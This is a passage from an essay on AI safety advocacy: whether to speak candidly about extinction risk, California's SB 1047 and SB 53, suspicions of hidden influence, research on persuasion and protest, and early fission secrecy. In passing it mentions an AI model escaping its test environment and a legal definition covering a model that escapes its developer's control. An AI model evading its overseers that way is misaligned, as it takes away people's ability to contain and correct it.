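Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the main problem, and he says a speaker can do this politely. She can tell a senator that he needn't agree with her, offer to explain her reasons another time, and meanwhile work with him on other matters. She also doesn't need to share Soares's near-certainty. One reader who disagreed with him about much else thought people should find a position they can state without embarrassment, even if that is only that the threat is real and deserves more attention.

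Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years. But an official who accepts a dinner invitation from people who worry about AI is probably more concerned than most, and some of Soares's friends suspected that such officials say what their supporters want to hear.

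Nate Soares thinks he and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Those who commented had careers and reputations to protect, so their willingness to publicly support such a blunt book is evidence that bluntness does not always repel serious people.

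These endorsements are much weaker evidence of how a typical official would react. Soares openly says that few of the famous people he and his co-author emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The two tried to keep a table of everyone they had approached, but it "devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. They also had no milder book for comparison, and the same five people might have endorsed one that put the risk at 10%.

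Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. Soares could reasonably say that these politicians already believed the warning and were waiting for others to speak first. A defender of guarded speech could reply that they understand politics and had judged that speaking openly would do too much damage.

### Speaking to what the audience believes

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agrees that people should state their concerns plainly and without shame, but in the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he objects to treating those concerns as obvious. He thinks a speaker should talk differently depending on whether the listener already agrees with a claim, rejects it, is unsure about it or has never considered it. Listeners who hear a contentious claim presented as common sense may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue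 or thinks they are stupid. They may also feel unable to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask for the reasons.

Shlegeris therefore tries to indicate which steps he expects people to find harder. He thinks it is easier to persuade someone that AI will matter enormously than that an AI might want to take people's resources. He learned to flag the harder steps partly from a mistake, after a critic complained that he had presented strange beliefs as obvious in a talk. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. He worried about people who spend so long hedging over whether the chance of extinction is 25% or 90% that they never convey that either figure would be an emergency.

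Shlegeris and Soares are not far apart on this point. An adviser can be candid and still allow for a listener's doubts by saying that she thinks AI may kill everyone, acknowledging that this sounds strange, and asking which part he doubts. They disagree more about how much candour has achieved. Shlegeris attributes the growing openness in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares says officials were already surprisingly receptive when he began meeting their staff in the summer of 2023, and gives part of the credit to people who explained the danger bluntly.

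The evidence that candour damages credibility is no better. Jimenez had heard second-hand of one person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. Other staffers told her the subject would be poorly received, but gave no specific examples. ControlAI's success in briefing British lawmakers is better evidence than either side's anecdotes from Washington, though ControlAI didn't give a milder briefing to a comparable group.

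A frank warning can also persuade a lawmaker without leading to a law. Congressman Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction and said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he co-chaired a task force on AI in the House of Representatives. According to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he accepted that people might be right to fear frontier models but said he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". Lieu needed an explanation of how the harm would happen and which rule would prevent it, and candour about extinction doesn't provide that by itself.

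### Two bills in California

People on both sides cite SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, as evidence for their view. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to plan for severe harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. Before training a model, they would also have needed to be able to shut it down, a requirement quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Soares therefore understates the bill in describing it as more or less a demand for annual safety reports.

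OpenAI, Google, Meta, prominent investors and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. The legislature weakened it and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the prospect of a de facto national standard had set off an intense lobbying campaign. Newsom did not dismiss the danger, but his office wrote that the bill fell short of a flexible and comprehensive answer to potential catastrophic risks (Crouse, 2024, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). He argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm.

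Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to design the bill around it. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder version might have become law. Soares disagreed, citing Senator Ted Cruz's warning that regulation would put America behind China and J.D. Vance's that it would protect established companies from newcomers. He thought these remarks showed that politicians had mistaken AI safety rules for ordinary industry regulation, because nobody had told them plainly what the rules were for.

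Shlegeris doubted that a stronger bill would have won anyone over. He thought it would have been easier to attack, and that the companies and investors lobbying against the bill were unlikely to change sides. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with a few more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he warned that hindsight might have made this memory too flattering. So the two men were partly judging the bill by different goals. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credited it with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Soares thinks its effect was somewhere between neutral and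 quite bad, because it implied that routine paperwork could deal with the problem.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also focused on the most powerful models but required much less of their developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
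| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of severe harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

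Soares's friend seems to have been right, since the same governor rejected the stronger bill and signed the weaker one, SB 53. The signing also casts doubt on Newsom's stated reason for the veto, because SB 53 does even less than the vetoed bill about dangerous models from small developers. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

However, the comparison tests the strength of the requirements, while Soares's argument is mainly about candour, and a bill can describe a grave danger but require little. SB 53 is fairly open about the danger: its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Wiener got Newsom to sign a bill with that language by pairing it with requirements that many companies could accept. This is some evidence against the claim that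 legislators must avoid talking about loss of control. It is also evidence against Soares's claim that a mild request makes people distrust a grave warning, unless Newsom signed the bill because he didn't take the warning seriously.

The two bills can't settle the argument because too much else had changed by 2025. AI systems had become more capable, a group of experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended similar transparency rules, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The fight over SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate. Nobody knows what would have happened to a bill that named extinction and asked for strong powers, because nobody introduced one in California. Soares concedes that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it wasn't evidence for one view over the other. The book's endorsements later surprised his friend, but the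 friend pointed out that blunt speech succeeding in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

### Why hidden motives make people suspicious

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a source of mistrust wider than guarded speech in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who share their worry when awarding jobs and grants. Ngo thought nobody could achieve much without some power, and he didn't accuse the community of selfishness. But he thought it sought power more than most other advocacy groups, because its members feel an urgent responsibility and concentrate on elites.

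Ngo argued that the world has strong defences against anyone who gathers power, whatever their motive. Outsiders can't easily check why someone wants influence, and ambitious people often invent good reasons afterwards. Sensible outsiders therefore look at who would gain power from a proposal and discount the explanation. Ngo wrote that AI safety had already provoked such reactions, including hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire donors and the movement for open-source AI. He recommended work that people are less likely to see as a grab for power, such as informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much control through AI. He also recommended worrying less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent.

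Several readers objected that OpenAI was itself seeking more power than almost any organisation in history, and that it would benefit if its critics became less influential. Ngo added a disclosure of his job, and replied that people already expect companies to seek power. Another reader doubted the comparison with other movements, since Ngo hadn't measured whether movements such as environmentalism seek less power. Habryka objected to treating rival groups as a single community. Ngo answered that the groups look much more alike to outsiders, as Baptists and Episcopalians do to people outside their churches.

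Some backlash would also happen even if nobody suspected the advocates' motives. Environmentalists make polluters pay for damage, and polluters resist because they don't want to pay. An AI company that faces an expensive audit has the same reason to fight it, even if the people proposing it are honest and powerless. One reader pointed out that the Gates Foundation seeks influence over dozens of governments without provoking enough resistance to stop it. A later reviewer thought Ngo's advice was of little use because AI safety will become polarised once prominent, however its advocates behave.

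Ngo's claim is more convincing as a warning about particular tactics than as a general law. If outsiders discount good intentions, a private adviser can't count on hers to excuse her once they learn that she hid them. If she is open about her intentions, outsiders will still be suspicious of her influence, but they will have one less good reason to be.

### The Washington fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a large funder connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that each of Chuck Schumer's three main Senate allies on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or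 a related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest and feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from rules on present harms. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay such fellows' salaries.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, denied that it was pursuing particular policies and said it didn't screen applicants for their ideology. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), a Chronicle of Philanthropy interview from that November, described Horizon as training people with technical knowledge because lawmakers struggle to keep up with new technology. The criticism and the reply could both be accurate. A fellow may do only what her senator asks, while a funder pays for the fellowship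 because it expects people with her background to take certain risks seriously.

Whether this was covert influence depends on what the host offices and the public knew about the funding and its purpose. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of its grants, so a determined reporter could find the funding. That is much better than a secret payment, but few voters read lists of grants, and many people felt they were learning of a hidden network.

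The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* presented the story as wealthy companies stoking fear of AI to get laws that would increase their profits. MIRI or ControlAI would want almost the opposite from such a network, though Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made the accusation easier to believe. In the discussion under *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, one member of the movement thought its funders should discuss whether working inside AI companies had created problems. He cited Holly Elmore's complaint that, to protect their influence there, the funders avoided paying for public campaigns.

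The story resurfaced in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from a foundation with the same main donors. It noted that one senator who had hosted a fellow later introduced a bill on chip exports, a subject on which many effective altruists have strong views, but it didn't establish that the fellow had influenced the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors held a wide range of views and that host offices directed the fellows' work. Some fellows had published criticisms of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

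The programme survived its exposure in the press. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and many fellows went on to permanent jobs in government. In their conversation soon after the first reports, Habryka and Jimenez were both glad that Politico had published them. Jimenez thought the reports had so far done very little to obstruct anyone's work, and hoped this would encourage people to be more open. She wished the people involved had told the story themselves first.

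Habryka was more worried about a worse revelation, that a close-knit group had concealed its influence. If officials discovered this, they might not know which members to trust and so push all of them out, including those who had concealed nothing. He thought the public now had a good reason to ask who was connected to whom, because Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, had lobbied in Washington until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and exposed an enormous fraud.

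### How the risk of exposure grows

The longer a group hides its real aim, the more likely it is to be exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10% each year, independent of earlier years, the chance of keeping the secret for five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of exposure. The 10% figure is invented, since nobody knows how often hidden aims come to light.

The last column of the table gives the break-even point for concealment. A group that gains one unit of influence by hiding its aim should expect to lose influence overall if being exposed would take away more units than the number in that column.

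| Length of campaign | Chance of exposure | Largest loss worth risking for one unit of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 19.5 |
| 1 year | 10% | 10 |
| 2 years | 19% | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 65% | 1.5 |

A longer campaign may also achieve more, which would justify risking a larger loss. But exposure does more damage over time, because an adviser has more relationships to lose and officials have more past advice to question. The annual risk probably rises too, since more people learn the secret and journalists pay more attention to influential groups. If ten people know and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of exposure is 18% in the first year and 64% within five years.

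Concealment is therefore most tempting to people who want one quick decision, or who expect superintelligence within a year or two and doubt anyone will find out in time. It suits the useful assistant badly, because she depends on an official's trust growing over years. An adviser who explains her main fear early avoids most of this risk. Even a group that wins a law in six months would have reason to be careful, because legislators could repeal the law if the secret came out, and the group would have to ask the same legislators for the next one.

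## What research on lobbying, protest and persuasion shows

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message, unlike the history of California's two bills. Experimenters give different messages to randomly chosen groups, so any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the messages. Most participants are ordinary people taking paid online surveys, so the results are a better guide to public campaigns than to a meeting with a senator's aide.

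### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

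The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

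This is good evidence that one person can worry about both. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose which worry to address, even if readers can take on a new worry without dropping an old one.

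### How far a message moves people

A short written argument changes opinion very little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, with 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with 20% of people raising their estimate and 15% lowering it. In a much smaller first round, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. Opponents would reply in a real debate, so the main round probably overstates the arguments' effect.

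The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24%, and a reader suggested that some may have lowered their estimates to match the experts. If so, the result may not count against the 2023 statement on extinction, which relied on eminent signatories but gave no figure.

A longer discussion seems to do more, at least for people who choose to attend one. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after Nate Soares presented the argument of his book and responded to objections, for about an hour in total. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average,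 and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less worried. The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey.

Specialists may be hard to persuade in general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts answered questions before and after short readings on AI risk, and their beliefs did not change significantly. New evidence would probably do more to persuade scientists than a better summary of the old arguments.

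The best tone for a message depends on its aim. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, reports an Oxford master's project that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture or nothing. The fearful article did most to raise people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, which described efforts to reduce the risk, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think that regulation would work. The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles might explain the results, and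 Johanna warns that the analysis was inexperienced. Still, the results suggest that people campaigning for a law should explain how it would help as well as why people should be afraid.

None of these studies followed up with participants weeks later. The closest evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an experiment in which people discussed British political issues with an AI model. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained after a month. If the six-point rise at Harvard faded at that rate, between two and three points would remain after a month.

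### Messages that lead to action

Campaigners usually want people to act, and extinction seems to be a poor subject for prompting action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. Part of the problem may also be that extinction has no victims yet to describe vividly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about an identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than statistics did.

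Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Forcing people to choose is a good way to rank messages, but it can't show that the lowest-ranked message has no effect. Participants also had to guess what would move them, and the researchers work for organisations that already wanted to mobilise the public.

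Social Change Lab's British trial used a stronger design, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different harms. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where the top subject, environmental harm, scored 100. Jobs, the top subject in the American study, scored 58. Both studies found that extinction does little to mobilise people, but their results differ on what campaigners should talk about instead. The best subject may vary between countries, or people may be bad at predicting what will make them act.

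Some campaigners would discuss both present harms and future catastrophes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, datacentres and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ending with future catastrophes. Liberal and conservative men and women in focus groups responded well to this sequence. Nobody compared it with a random alternative, so its advantage is unproven, but it would let campaigners start with familiar harms without hiding the one they fear most.

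The clearest evidence that changing minds differs from getting people to act comes from research on causes other than AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments included 14,779 people, who counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

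The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest gain in signatures of the eight strategies, 16.2 points. A mixture of every strategy produced the largest gain, 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

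If this holds for AI, a campaigner whose audience already wants regulation should spend less time explaining the danger and more time asking for something specific. ControlAI's briefings do both. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes very little effort. A trial of climate messages in 63 countries suggests that harder tasks may need a different approach. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share information but, according to an article on Resilience, backfired when the researchers measured behaviour that took more effort. Extinction warnings might likewise spread widely online without getting people to attend meetings.

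### Quiet politics

Political scientists have studied whether public attention changes what governments do. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect who controls large companies and who loses their job, but voters rarely take an interest in them. Culpepper found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted, because they understood the subject better than legislators, who deferred to them, and had more capacity to lobby. He thought these advantages mattered more than campaign donations. Managers had much less control over rules on executive pay, which voters did notice.

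AI companies should have an even greater advantage when few people are watching. A legislator can hire a lawyer who understands takeovers, but an AI company may be the only one that knows what its unreleased model can do. Officials have to rely on the company's tests, or on an institute that needs the company's cooperation. Culpepper's theory therefore predicts that rules made with little public attention will mostly suit the companies. An independent adviser such as CeSIA can offer officials a second opinion, but it competes with the companies in the setting where they have the most influence.

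Public attention to AI in general may not change this. Voters can care intensely about chatbots and datacentres while ignoring the rules for a model that a company uses only internally, and those rules may matter most for superintelligence. Campaigners would have to draw attention to the particular decision. Critics did this with Anthropic's draft federal law, and the company promised to rewrite part of it.

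After voters force a government to act, specialists still have to write the details, such as testing standards, which even a very attentive public can't draft. Private advisers could help most at this stage, when the companies regain some of their advantage.

### When an appeal to the public helps

Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) examines why interest groups sometimes appeal to the public instead of relying on meetings with politicians. Such an appeal can show politicians that voters already care about an issue, and can make more voters care. A group with an unpopular position has good reason to keep its lobbying private. Kollman compared groups' tactics with opinion polls and argued that groups are more likely to go public when their position is popular.

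It is hard to tell whether public campaigns or private lobbying works better. Public campaigns may succeed more often because groups choose them for popular causes, and private lobbying may look effective because the requests are small. In a 2019 study of European Union legislation, Iskander De Bruycker and Jan Beyers found that going public helped most when the group's position already had public support, and that neither approach was always better.

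For AI, this favours a public campaign for safety requirements over one for a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which American voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban, with negligible differences between the parties. The institute campaigns for regulation, but most of its questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is a harder test than asking whether people want AI to be safe. Advocates of compulsory testing can already show politicians this support, without first having to change as many minds as advocates of a ban would.

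Defenders of existing policy also have an advantage. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that most policies stayed the same over four years and that the side opposing change usually won. The side with more money won less consistently than one might expect, partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side.

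The defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a famous victory for public campaigning studied by Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo, fits this pattern. Business groups supported this treaty on intellectual property and had helped to shape it through their access to officials. Citizen groups organised protests across Europe in early 2012, and that July the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39. The protesters only had to stop something, as do people who oppose a new datacentre in their town. But campaigners who want a pause have to get a new law passed and then enforced, because existing law lets companies keep training larger models. Local victories over datacentres are therefore weak evidence that a national campaign for a pause would succeed.

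### What radical protest does to moderates

The protest tactics that attract the most attention also tend to be unpopular. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff called this the activist's dilemma in a 2020 paper. In six experiments, people read about protests by several movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. They supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. People thought the extreme actions were immoral and so identified less with the protesters.

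Yet radicals can increase support for moderate groups in the same movement, which is called a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group. Those who had also read about a radical group saw the moderates as more reasonable by comparison and supported them more.

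Radical tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. The most prominent radicals on AI, such as MIRI, make extreme demands by conventional means like writing books and meeting officials. These experiments therefore offer little support for Holly Elmore's hope that demands for a pause would make licensing look moderate. Legislators might still respond differently from the public, since they have to compare actual bills.

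Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. The survey can't rule out other causes, because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests. Ostarek is research director of Social Change Lab, which advises campaigners.

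Another British study, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, did use random assignment. Researchers collected mainstream news articles about disruptive protests and selected 100, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. The readers were more likely to treat the environment as an important issue. Because the articles were real and included some with hostile headlines, the result is a better guide to the effects of protest in practice than a result based on an invented story would be.

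These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of support. A road blockade can damage the protesters' reputation, help a more moderate group and put their shared subject in the news. Transformer cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular. Social Change Lab credits them with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress on policy.

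AI campaigners may not get the same benefit, because most British people already knew Friends of the Earth and could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil, but few could name any AI safety organisation. If a protester outside an AI company does something alarming, the public may blame everyone who warns about extinction. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted by Transformer, fears that a popular movement could lead people to associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over an alleged threat by an activist who reportedly belonged to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI quickly condemned violence.

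Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, drew sympathetic coverage, and the Democratic vote rose in nearby counties. When protesters were violent, coverage shifted to crime and disorder. Wasow estimates that violent protest in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Race shaped that response in ways that won't apply to AI, but the study measured actual votes, which a survey experiment cannot measure.

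### Why a majority often changes nothing

Polls in many countries show large majorities for regulating AI, but most of those countries have few laws that bind frontier companies. One reason is that the public gives AI low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey predates the warnings of autumn 2026, but it shows that a policy can have wide support from people who give it little thought.

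How strongly voters feel also matters, because a politician cares most about the people who would change their vote. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters, 700 want an AI law and 200 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over it, passing the law would gain a politician 14 votes and lose 20. If a campaign raises the supporters' share to 5%, the gain rises to 35 votes and the loss stays at 20, although nobody has changed their mind about the law. Increasing commitment among supporters can therefore matter more than winning over opponents.

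Concern about AI used to be shallow. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. More recent British evidence suggests stronger concern. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that 85% of people want stronger laws to make AI safe, and that those who favour regulation are more likely to vote and be politically active than those who don't. It also found that 69% were concerned about AI's future and only 19% excited, and that the concerned group felt more strongly than the excited one. Weak concern is therefore a less convincing explanation for why people might not vote on AI in Britain than it was in America three years earlier. But a committed voter who wants AI laws may still choose a party for its policy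 on tax or immigration.

AI companies can pay people to fight a compulsory audit. Every voter would gain from the audit, but most never write to support it because one letter hardly affects whether it becomes law. Leading the Future, a network of political funds whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Politicians who oppose such a network can expect a well-funded challenger, but they may lose nothing by ignoring a large, passive majority.

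Finally, public attention has to last long enough to pass a law. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letter and extinction statement of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, with news of suicides linked to chatbots. The British campaign against the slave trade, which one PauseAI organiser takes as a model, took twenty years, from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait two decades. Their best chance is to have a workable bill and willing legislators ready before the next surge of attention, because the public may have lost interest by the time anyone drafts a new one.

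## How nuclear physicists and geneticists used secrecy and publicity

Nuclear physicists and geneticists both feared that their own research could cause a disaster. Between 1939 and 1946, the physicists tried secrecy, private appeals to officials and a public campaign. In the 1970s, the geneticists made their fears public early, then wrote most of the rules themselves. These histories have no control groups, but they follow real decisions over several years, which a survey experiment can't do.

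### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the process might power a bomb. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they suspected Szilard of wanting money because he had patented the idea.

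In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split uranium. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

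Besides the physicists at Columbia, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was the one likely to find out whether splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard wrote to him in February that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that a cable would follow if they agreed to. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie that week but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published evidence of the neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found them too, and Szilard had just persuaded Fermi to delay publishing their papers.

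On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival American laboratory promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported a related result. He then replied that he would publish. In April his group published a paper estimating that each split atom released three or four neutrons. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

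The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the French refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in a journal. Weart, who used the group's papers and interviews, found several other reasons. The French had heard of the plan only from two refugees with little standing, and doubted that everyone would stick to it. They worried that rivals would get the credit, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power, and they thought power stations were much closer than bombs. They also expected copies to reach Germany anyway, and Joliot-Curie believed in open science. Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them. The plan was a unanimous strategy in Yudkowsky's 2008 scheme, since one refusal was enough to defeat it.

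MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard, says that his effort largely ended with that refusal. But the physicists had much more success with secrecy in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and Columbia withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in one. German scientists mismeasured carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, began asking journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks American physicists were censoring their whole field without any government order.

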